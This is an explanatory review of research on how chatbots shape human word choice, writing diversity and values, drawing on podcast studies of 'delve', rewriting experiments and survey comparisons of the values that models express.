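To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had three early GPT models polish thousands of scientific abstracts. They then gave each word a score:

score = ln[p_GPT / (1 − p_GPT)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)].

Here p_GPT is the share of polished abstracts that contain the word, and p_human is the share of the originals that do. A word scores zero if the models use it as often as people do. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4, so polishing multiplied the odds of finding it in an abstract by more than 50 (e⁴ ≈ 55). "Underscore", "comprehend", "bolster" and "boast" came next. The team ranked 3,535 words and paid most attention to the top 1% (36 words).

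### A synthetic control for each word

To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues did not extend a straight line, as the studies of scientific abstracts did. They built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that had followed the same course as "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT:

ŷ_t = Σ w_j y_jt, with every w_j ≥ 0 and Σ w_j = 1.

In this formula, y_jt is the logarithm of the share of episodes in month t that contain comparison word j, and w_j is that word's weight. The weights are those that make the mix follow "delve" most closely before the release. The same weights give the expected level of "delve" in later months.

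For science and technology podcasts, the most heavily weighted words in the control were "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). They seem unrelated because the method matches words by past changes in frequency and ignores their meaning. Synonyms would make a worse comparison, because if people said "delve" in place of "explore", "explore" would become rarer and the gap between the two would exaggerate the rise of "delve". The researchers therefore excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", along with words that the GPT models clearly favour or avoid. They cannot rule out that ChatGPT has affected the remaining words too.

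The researchers checked the method with two kinds of placebo test, which look for an effect where there should be none. In the first, they repeated the procedure for 100 of the comparison words, as if ChatGPT favoured those. After the release, none of them diverged from its control as much as "delve" did, relative to how well the control had fitted before. The probability of "delve" ranking first among 101 words by chance is 1/101, or about 1%. In the second, they pretended that ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. The average trend of the 36 top words barely changed at those dates and turned upwards only at about the real one.

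### What happened to "delve" and the other words

The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its control in each kind of podcast, with 95% intervals in brackets. The general sample covers podcasts on all topics.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
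| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

In science and technology podcasts, 144 episodes contained "delve" for every 100 that the control predicted. The increase was just as large without the ten shows that used the word most, so a few enthusiasts did not cause it. The evidence is weaker for education and business. Sports podcasts and the general sample showed no clear rise, although the intervals are too wide to exclude a moderate one. Yakura told Worldcrunch that not all social groups use ChatGPT equally, which could explain the difference. The result for the general sample matters most for the population as a whole, and it gives little reason to think that most podcast speakers took up the word.

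The team tested the other top words only in science and technology podcasts, over the first 18 months. Of the 36 words, 28 rose relative to their controls, 13 of them credibly (the 95% interval excluded zero). Eight fell, two of them credibly. One of those two was "underscore", which became much more common in scientific papers.

The average change was modest. Relative to their controls, the 36 words' trend steepened by 0.030 a year in base-10 logarithms, a rise of about 11% over 18 months. The researchers also report that the typical word peaked about 50% above its control, but the peak of a fluctuating series overstates its usual level. Speakers seem to have picked up some of the words ChatGPT favours, but the words that GPT models avoid did not become rarer in speech.

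"Delve" had lost its whole gain by the end of 2025, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls.

### The same 17 podcasts before and after

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 1,326 episodes (22.1 million words) from 17 popular conversational podcasts on science and technology, with equal numbers from before and after 2022 for each podcast. They looked for 34 words that had surged in scientific writing. Fourteen of them, including "commendable", never occurred, which shows how bookish this vocabulary is.

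The other 20 words rose by about 23% on average, in a calculation that gives less weight to the rarest. The 87 synonyms used for comparison, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve", rose by only 3%, which was not significant.

The reported 23% rise is probably somewhat too high. The later episodes contain more words than the earlier ones, and the published average matches what the formula gives for raw word counts. Using the researchers' listed rates per million words gives a rise of about 16%. The same correction would turn the synonyms' small rise into a small fall, so the difference between the AI-favoured words and their synonyms would remain.

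Of the 20 individual words tested, 14 became more common, but only five of those increases were statistically significant: "surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant". Six words became less common, and the decreases for "realm" and "crucial" were significant. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The table shows seven words that both teams studied.

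| Word | Uses per million words before 2022 | After 2022 | Change | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141% | yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140% | yes |
| meticulous | 0.46 | 1.03 | +126% | no |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% | no |
| showcase | 1.37 | 1.46 | +6% | no |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25% | yes |
| groundbreaking | 3.20 | 1.89 | −41% | no |

Yakura and colleagues found credible rises for all seven. The two studies' results therefore match for "surpass" and "boast" but conflict for "crucial". One possible reason is that Anderson and colleagues compared raw rates, without a control for each word. They also included episodes from 2025, when some AI-favoured words had already started to decline.

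The counts are also small. Judging by the rates, "meticulous" went from about five uses to twelve, and "delve" from about 32 to 50, so a few talkative guests could affect the result. Lex Fridman's long interview show supplied about a fifth of the words in the earlier period and nearly a third in the later one. If its guests use "surpass" more than other people do, the word would seem to spread even if nobody had changed their speech.

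### A guessing game with a chatbot

A podcast recording is not enough to tell whether a speaker has ever used a chatbot. To test a chatbot's effect directly, Yakura and colleagues recruited 500 people online in April 2026 for an experiment whose design and analysis they had registered in advance. They excluded four who reported a colour vision deficiency, leaving 496 in the analysis.

The experiment had four stages:

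1. Each participant played 12 rounds of a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The participant saw six pictures and had to work out from the chatbot's typed answers which one it was describing, then described that picture aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to stick to one of two synonyms for nine things, such as "mug" or "cup", "repair" or "fix", and "glossy" or "shiny".
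2. The participant did arithmetic and pattern puzzles for three minutes.
3. With the chatbot gone, the participant described three new pictures aloud, for an imaginary person who would play the game later.
4. The participant saw nine more pictures and chose between the two synonyms for each.

The table shows how often people used each word when they had an opportunity to.

| Stage | Chatbot's word | The alternative |
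|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| New pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |
| Choice between the two words | 63% | 37% |

The chatbot used randomly chosen synonyms, so people's earlier preference for "cup" or "mug" cannot explain the difference. Only 15 participants, or 3%, noticed the pattern in the chatbot's wording. Participants seem to have adopted its words automatically, much as Trudgill thinks people do when they accommodate to each other face to face.

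The researchers interpret the result as lexical entrenchment, in which repeated exposure to a word makes a speaker more likely to use it later without prompting. That may be right, but three minutes of puzzles is a short test of memory. The participants were also still describing pictures for someone who would play the same game, so they had a reason to keep words that had just worked. To show that the habit lasts, researchers would need to test people days or weeks later, on a task unrelated to the chatbot.

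The words were also easy to adopt. The researchers chose pairs of familiar words with no strong difference in formality, and nearly all the participants were native speakers. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can influence which of two words people choose when they already know both. "Delve" and "meticulous" are rarer and more formal, and someone who says them may stand out.

Ordinary chats may also have less effect than a game about naming things. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared how people wrote to two versions of a chatbot, one of which used more positive words, and found no clear evidence that users adopted those words. But chatbots can give people more words to copy than human partners do. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) studied people speaking a second language. The AI partner talked so much more than the human partners that the researchers had to correct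 for this when comparing how many words people adopted.

### Other explanations for the rise

AI-favoured words might have spread even without ChatGPT. In the longer news records that Juzek examined, covering ten languages from 2012 to 2024, many of these words were already becoming slightly more common before its release, and their use grew faster afterwards. Anderson and colleagues compared only two periods, so a steady trend could account for much of what they found. A word whose use grows by 5% a year becomes about 22% more common in four years, roughly the time between the midpoints of their two periods. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened without LLMs. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Juzek says that "causality is really hard to show".

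The larger study deals with this problem much better. Each control follows its word's earlier trend, and the tests with false dates showed no similar acceleration before ChatGPT. Chatbots may still have sped up a rise already under way, as television may have done with London consonants in Glasgow.

Changes of topic explain some of the rises. "Align" became more common in the 17 podcasts, but their guests may have talked more about aligning AI with human values. When Yakura and colleagues ignored ChatGPT's preferences and looked for the words whose use had changed most clearly, they found falls in "pandemic" and "vaccine" and rises in "python" and "gpu" (a type of computer chip), which is why they select words by GPT score. This method works well for "boast" and "meticulous", which suit any topic. "Innovative" and "groundbreaking" also rose, but the method works less well for them because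 people tend to use them when talking about new technology.

The speakers may have changed as well. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, notes that a rise in certain words reflects changes in both how people write and who is writing. Similarly, Yakura and colleagues sampled new podcast episodes for each quarter, so the later ones may come from different kinds of people. Anderson and colleagues avoided part of this problem by following the same shows, although the guests still changed.

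Scripted passages are the hardest explanation to rule out. Anderson and colleagues could not remove all the advertisements and prepared questions from their transcripts, though they think these make up only a small part of each episode. In the larger study, the filters checked only the middle of each episode, but a word counts if it is used even once anywhere in an episode, and episodes average 54 minutes. If a host read out an introduction written by a chatbot, such as "today we delve into the history of tea", and then chatted freely for an hour, the episode could pass both filters and add to the count for "delve".

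This explanation would also fit the other results. Hosts of science and business shows may use chatbots for their introductions more than sports hosts do, and the word would disappear from introductions once newer models used it less. Counting only the words in the middle of each episode would test this. The experiment makes it plausible that people really adopt such words, but it cannot show how much of the words' rise in podcasts came from adoption.

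Finally, speakers may have copied other people. Yakura suggested to Worldcrunch that people who don't use ChatGPT could pick up its words from friends who do. The rise would still be a consequence of ChatGPT's release, and it would mean chatbots can influence people who never use them. But neither podcast study can separate this route from direct use or from reading chatbot-written text. Anderson and colleagues say researchers would have to follow the same speakers over time and record how much AI-generated language they encounter, how they use AI and how their vocabulary changes.

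### Why "delve" came back down

In podcasts, the gap between "delve" and its control peaked around the middle of 2024. That spring, researchers identified words typical of ChatGPT, and "delve" was becoming a public joke. In May, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-4o, available to free users. Yakura and colleagues think that speakers began to avoid the word and that the models changed too.

The models certainly changed. The researchers had several of them revise arXiv abstracts and compared the odds of finding "delve" before and after.

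| Model | Odds of "delve" after revision, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 380 times |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 times |
| GPT-4o | 40 times |
| GPT-5 | 0.7 times |

GPT-4o still used "delve" far more than people did, but much less than GPT-3.5 had, so anyone who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o would have seen the word less often. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, removes it from abstracts more often than it adds it.

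The timing in written text suggests that stigma came first. Geng and Trotta found that use of these words in arXiv abstracts began to fall in April 2024, a month before GPT-4o came out, so the new model cannot have started the decline. In speech, the decline began after both the stigma and GPT-4o's release, so the dates alone cannot separate their effects.

In the general sample, use of "delve" ended up 35% below the control, even though it had never clearly risen there. If people had only stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have returned to about the control's level. People who had not picked up the word may therefore have learned to avoid it. Speakers who wanted to distance themselves from AI would do this, just as the islanders on Martha's Vineyard moved away from mainland speech.

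That conclusion is tentative. The controls are projected from patterns before December 2022, and by early 2026 those projections extended more than three years. "Delve" was below its control in all five kinds of podcast, which could mean that everyone was avoiding it or that the controls had drifted too high. The interval for this gap excludes zero only in the general sample. For science and technology podcasts, the safest reading is that "delve" returned to roughly where it would have been without ChatGPT.

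Words do not seem to disappear from speech just because researchers have listed them as possible signs of AI writing. "Meticulous" and "showcasing" were on such lists by April 2024. In arXiv abstracts, "showcasing" peaked in the first three months of that year and then declined, but "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated in podcasts. Writers can delete such words from a draft, but speakers have to catch themselves mid-sentence and may do so only for a word as notorious as "delve".

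The stigma can also affect people who used the word long before ChatGPT. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) discusses the popular claim that ChatGPT got "delve" from African workers who helped train it. The evidence for that claim is weak, but listeners who believe it may hear African English as a sign of AI. Yakura and colleagues write that people may also associate words like "delve" with low skill or uncritical use of AI. That would be a problem for non-native speakers who rely on chatbots for help with formal English.

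These studies may be hard to repeat with newer models. For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, millions of people used mainly one model, GPT-3.5, whose word choices were very distinctive. People now use several companies' models, and GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the telltale words. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, says that the models' word choices will become harder to tell apart from people's. Researchers may then have to look for the models' influence in how people build sentences and present ideas.

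## Whether writers become more alike

Counts of AI-favoured words do not measure whether writers are becoming more alike, so researchers have also compared texts directly. They have studied published writing, texts that a model revised, and texts that people wrote with a model's suggestions. Some studies compare style and others compare ideas, and the two do not always change together.

### Stories, local news and scientific abstracts

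The largest comparison comes from Sourati and colleagues, whose test of AI rewriting found less variance among the revised texts. The final version of their study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It also follows three kinds of published writing from January 2018 onwards:

- 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts, up to November 2024
- 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States, up to November 2023
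- 80,238 arXiv abstracts on computer vision and language technology, up to November 2024

The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity. Four are measures of vocabulary, such as the share of distinct words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across all the texts and averaged the five variances.

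They then fitted this model to the monthly figures:

variance = a + b₁ × Time + b₂ × Onset + b₃ × Post.

Time counts from the start of the data, so b₁ is the trend before ChatGPT's release. Onset is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, so b₂ is any sudden jump at the release. Post counts from the release, so b₃ is the change in the trend. The table gives the estimates in the study's own units, and its last column adds b₁ and b₃ to give the trend after the release.

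| Source | Old trend (b₁) | Jump (b₂) | Change in trend (b₃) | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0014 | −0.0022 |
| Patch | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 | −0.0019 |
| Reddit | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0021 | −0.0023 |

In all three sources, variance fell faster after ChatGPT's release than before. ArXiv abstracts were already becoming more alike, and their variance then fell nearly three times as fast. At Patch, variance had been rising slightly and then began to fall, but the change was barely significant (p = 0.049) and is based on a single year of data.

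Sourati and colleagues describe an immediate shock as well as a gradual effect, but only Patch shows a significant immediate drop. That drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because few local reporters can have been using it in its first weeks. A change in the kinds of articles Patch published could also have caused the drop.

The averages of the five measures rose over the same period, so these texts shifted as well as becoming more alike. The two changes may be partly connected. For example, the share of distinct words cannot go above 100%, so texts that move towards that limit have less room to differ.

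### Whether AI use explains the decline

If chatbots caused the narrowing, it should follow the spread of AI text. The researchers estimated that spread with a detection program called Binoculars. They then tested whether the share of AI text in earlier months helped predict changes in variance beyond what earlier variance alone could predict. It did on arXiv, using the previous five months, and on Reddit, using the previous 20 months, but not at Patch.

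Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected local news. But the Patch test had very little chance of finding an effect, because it estimated about 40 coefficients from about 50 months of data, only a year of which came after ChatGPT's release. The Reddit result is also less certain than its p-value of 0.002 suggests, because that test estimated as many coefficients from about 60 months of data. Both tests show only that one series tends to move before another, which could happen because something else drives both.

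Even if AI use did cause the decline, people's own writing may not have changed, because the monthly figures include texts that a model wrote. When a share β of texts comes from machines, the total variance is

σ² = (1 − β)σ_h² + βσ_m² + β(1 − β)(μ_h − μ_m)²,

where σ_h² and σ_m² are the variances among human and machine texts, and μ_h and μ_m are their averages. Suppose that machines write a fifth of the texts, and that these have the same average complexity as human texts but half the variance. Total variance then falls by 10% without anybody writing differently. If the two averages are far apart, the last term can instead push the total up.

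Readers would see less variety in either case. But to show that people themselves write more alike, researchers would have to measure how much texts written without AI vary, and detectors are too unreliable with lightly edited texts to cleanly identify the ones written without AI.

### The same texts before and after rewriting

The rewriting test makes clear which texts people wrote and which a model revised. Sourati and colleagues had three models revise 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT, using 12 neutral prompts such as "Rephrase the following text". The table shows how variance changed with two of these prompts.

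| Model | arXiv, rephrase | arXiv, grammar | Reddit, rephrase | Reddit, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

Variance fell after AI revision in 11 of the 12 cases, although the fall was not significant when Gemini rephrased Reddit stories. Variance did not fall when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

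The revised texts largely kept their meaning. On a measure where identical texts score 1, 87% of the pairs of original and revised texts scored above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs from Reddit and found almost no differences in content.

All three models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. The test also covers only people who accept a complete rewrite. Someone who accepts only a few suggestions would keep more of their own style.

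### Clues to who wrote a text

People's writing differs slightly with their age, politics and personality. To see whether these differences remain after revision, Sourati and colleagues used texts by people whose traits were known from other records. The texts included speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, essays by 2,348 students and Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had filled in a questionnaire on moral values.

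The researchers trained programs to predict each trait from the original texts, then tested them on the rewritten ones. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the programs' advantage over random guessing was lost on the rewritten texts.

| Trait | Random guess | Original | Rewritten | Advantage lost |
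|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

The study reports an average drop of six points after rewriting. The programs' advantage on the original texts was only 11 to 20 points, so rewriting removed between a third and a half of it for most traits and nearly all of it for age.

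The errors also followed a pattern. After rewriting, the programs more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats, younger speakers as older ones and women as men. They also tended to rate authors as less empathetic than their questionnaires indicated. This suggests that the models make texts sound more like one kind of author, in addition to making authors harder to tell apart.

These figures may overstate the loss, because the programs had learned only from original texts. If a model replaces one sign of age with another, a program trained on rewritten texts might still detect the new one.

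Sourati and colleagues also checked which individual clues disappeared. In the original speeches, men used fewer negative emotion words than women, and rewriting largely erased this difference. The link between religious words and concern for purity remained. But some of the other clues they count as lost had barely changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it no longer significant.

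Psychologists use such clues to detect depression or the risk of suicide, and an AI-polished message could hide them. But it could also protect writers' privacy by hiding the clues from an employer or a government that wanted to profile them.

### Indian and American writers

The closest written counterpart to dialect levelling is an experiment reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024). The participants were 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some, chosen at random, wrote alone, while the others saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept with a key press.

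The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for food, and Christmas first for festivals. Although it adjusted once a writer had typed something Indian, Indians had to alter its suggestions more often than Americans did. Indians also relied on it more, with the model supplying an average of 53% of their text, compared with 42% for Americans.

With AI, texts became more alike both within each country and between the two. The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. To see whose writing had changed, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with what the other group wrote alone. AI shifted Indians' writing toward Americans' natural style more than it shifted Americans' writing toward Indians', though both effects were small.

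A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the leave requests, which mentioned no national dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Since 55% of the writers in the AI group were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right almost as often. So the AI had removed most of the differences the program could use to tell the two countries' emails apart.

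Better grammar does not seem to explain the result. Suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, and the reduction among Indians was not significant. The detail in the essays also changed. One participant writing without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another writing with AI mentioned family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Essays on biryani lost regional recipes and side dishes and gained phrases like "rich flavors".

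The evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about was weaker. Three of the 36 Indians with AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 without AI did. An Indian public figure was the choice of 44% of those with AI and 54% of those without. With groups this small, both differences could be due to chance. The study also overstates the certainty of its similarity results, because it treats thousands of pairs of texts as independent when they come from 118 people.

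Like the newcomers to an established region, the Indian participants did more of the adjusting. But they never met the Americans whose style they moved towards, and the experiment did not test how participants wrote afterwards. It therefore shows how texts can become more alike, but not that people's own English had changed.

### Better stories with less variety

Two texts can express the same idea in different words. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could get one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five.

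Six hundred readers then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by writers who worked alone. Usefulness meant mainly how publishable the story seemed. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test. With access to five ideas, they did about as well as the most creative writers.

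But the stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories by people who worked alone averaged 90.0 in similarity to the rest of their group. Access to one idea raised this by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of people who worked alone spanned 8.1 points, so Doshi and Hauser describe the increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. This comparison is rough because the range depends on the two most extreme stories.

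The effect may depend on where the ideas come from. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from different AI personas. The stories were slightly less alike than those of people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. One of the study's headings says that diversity "increased", which the results do not establish. Still, even with only 97 stories, the estimates were precise enough to make it unlikely that similarity rose as much as it did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

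de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but significant increase in similarity among people who used AI. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, gives its size as d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the AI group would show more similarity than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

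Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It also appeared when studies compared essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common, but there were few such studies.

*Who Thinks First?* (2026) found a case where people's essays moved towards the AI's without becoming more like each other. On a measure of how widely essays differed in meaning, the four groups scored between 0.179 and 0.188, with those who wrote without AI at or near the bottom of that range. Essays by the AI alone scored only 0.065, so people with AI help had clearly not just handed in what it wrote. Yet on the main dimension along which the essays varied, those by people with an ordinary chatbot were, on average, the closest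 to the AI's.

### Why individuals may conform too much

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. Each writer who accepts an AI's idea produces a better story, but readers have a narrower selection to choose from.

Thejaswi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to style. In their mathematical model, writers choose how strongly to conform to a shared LLM, weighing clearer and more fluent work against the loss of their own distinctive style. Each writer's distinctiveness also benefits others, but the writer has no personal reason to take that into account, so writers can conform more than is best for the group.

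The researchers call the resulting loss the "price of monoculture." It is finite in any particular case but has no general upper limit, and it can grow very large when people care much more about standing out than about keeping to their own preferred style.

In the model, if writers all adapt to the same style and each exchange closes 5% of the remaining distance to it, half the distance is gone after 14 exchanges and 90% after 45. The group converges only as fast as its slowest writer adapts. Nobody has measured these rates in real writers.

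### New websites

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found clearer signs of narrowing in content than in style on the wider web. The study sampled English-language websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. By mid-2025, a detector classed about 35% of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

The researchers tested six common beliefs about the effects of AI text by checking whether each supposed effect was stronger in months with more AI text.

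| Belief | Supported | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas are becoming less varied | yes | 0.004 |
| Writing is becoming more cheerful | yes | 0.0003 |
| Writing styles are becoming more alike | no | 0.17 |
| False statements are becoming more common | no | 0.27 |
| Pages link to fewer outside sources | no | 0.48 |
| Pages are getting longer but saying less | no | 0.89 |

In a survey for the study, Americans agreed most often that individual styles were disappearing (83.0%), while 60.9% agreed that the range of ideas was shrinking.

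The result for style does not show that styles have stayed as varied as before. The correlation was 0.24, and with about 33 monthly samples it would have had to reach roughly 0.34 to be significant. The researchers also compared only the longest paragraph from each page. Their finding is therefore compatible with the fall in variance that Sourati and colleagues measured on particular sites.

The monthly correlation for ideas could also have come from anything else that changed steadily over those three years. A direct comparison of sites is more informative. Sites with AI text had an average similarity to one another of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other sites, a difference of 33%. Both figures are low because most websites are unrelated. Visokay and colleagues found much more AI text on .com sites than on .gov and .edu ones, so sites with AI text might resemble each other partly because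 more of them are selling something.

### After the tool is gone

If people's texts are alike only because the same model helped to write them, variety should return when people work without it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) with 61 university students over a week. Each day, the students listed creative uses for an everyday object and proposed new features for a product. They all worked alone on the first and last days, and half of them used ChatGPT on the five days in between.

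The ChatGPT group did better on those five days, and its ideas were also more alike. When the group lost access to ChatGPT on the seventh day, most of its advantage in quality disappeared. On day 30, all the students listed uses for a sponge without help. The average similarity among ideas was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other group, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 on the first day.

The longest of these experiments followed people for a month, but its evidence is thin because it comes from one task and about 30 students in each group. The paper is also inconsistent about quality. Its text says the groups were equally creative on day 30, but one of its tables lists a significant advantage in novelty for the former ChatGPT users.

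De Rooij and Biskjaer also found what they call preliminary evidence of lasting similarity in the few studies that tested for it.

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, found that whether people become more alike depends on the kind of help they get. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,100 people. In one, participants thought of unusual uses for three objects in turn, such as a tyre or a shoe. One group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, another saw seven general strategies based on a well-known brainstorming checklist, and a third had no help. After playing the computer game Snake for a minute, everyone thought of uses for a new object without help.

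People who had seen the strategies produced more similar ideas than people who had never had help, but people who had seen ready-made ideas did not. This is surprising, because the researchers had designed the strategies to work like a coach and leave the thinking to the participant. A likely reason is that people can reuse a strategy for any object, while a use for a tyre is little help with a bottle.

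The students in the longer study may have picked up general approaches in the same way during their five days with ChatGPT. But a teacher who gave a whole class the same checklist might also make its ideas more alike, and neither experiment included a group that got its advice from a person.

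## Whether users take up the values chatbots express

A value is a priority, such as tradition, equality or personal freedom, that guides many choices. A change in values is therefore broader than starting to say "meticulous" after months of using ChatGPT, or turning against the death penalty because a chatbot argued against it. A person who came to care less about tradition might think differently about divorce, religious schooling and the care of elderly parents, even if they had never discussed any of these with a chatbot.

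Evidence that chatbots change users' words or opinions does not establish that they change users' values. Players in Yakura and colleagues' guessing game adopted a chatbot's words without noticing, but a person can switch from "mug" to "cup" without any change in morals. Opinions can also change while values stay the same. For example, someone who cares about road safety may stop supporting a speed limit after learning that it has not reduced accidents. To show that a value had changed, researchers would have to find a lasting shift in the same direction across several related opinions. Most chatbot experiments measure opinions on single issues, soon after participants use the chatbot.

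### How researchers measure a model's values

To measure the values a chatbot expresses, researchers usually give its model questionnaires that social scientists give people. In the World Values Survey, for example, people in dozens of countries rate how justifiable actions such as divorce and euthanasia are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Another questionnaire describes a fictional person who holds a certain value, and respondents say how much they resemble that person. Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, researchers often ask each question many times.

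Other tests present a dilemma or a practical decision and record what the model chooses. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models from four American companies were confident that drivers should avoid pedestrians but uncertain about assisted suicide.

Some researchers study what models write on request, because few users ask a chatbot to rate something like divorce from 1 to 10. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 3,916 templates for writing requests with 212 political issues, both drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Each issue was framed in three ways, which gave about 2.5 million prompts. On a subset of 20 issues, the responses of every model tested were closer to the opinions of US Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

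### Whose values the answers resemble

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, who had answered the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024. They put the survey's questions on values and opinions to each model 20 times, in English, and used its most common answer. They scored the agreement between a person and a model on each question as

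A = 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R,

where a_p is the person's answer, a_m is the model's and R is the number of possible answers. Averaging over the questions gives one score for each person and model.

The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people, and to those of people in the more Western countries of Europe. A person's country predicted the agreement score about as well as 15 social characteristics combined, and the two together predicted it much better than either alone. A chatbot's answers can therefore be close to a country's average and still be far from those of many people who live there.

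The table gives results for seven of the ten models. The scores cover only the questions that all ten answered.

| Model | Average agreement | Refusals | Questions with the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 12.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 4.6% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 8.5% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 20.8% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 1.7% | 28.3% |
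| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 0.8% | 66.0% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always picked the middle of a five-point scale would never be more than two steps from anyone and would score at least 0.6 with every person. The method is better at showing which groups a model resembles than at grading the model. The scores also leave out eight questions that some models refused to answer. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, so the scores may miss some of the issues that divide people most.

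A model's country of origin makes little difference to the values it expresses, even though the Chinese government requires Chinese companies' models to embed socialist values. Haslett and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models 19 questions from the World Values Survey and compared the pattern of their answers with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. On their measure of similarity, 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The models scored about 0.30 higher on similarity to the Americans than to the Chinese, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for models made in China.

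A similar lean appeared on a 36-item questionnaire about moral priorities such as loyalty and purity. It is a weaker test of national values, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's.

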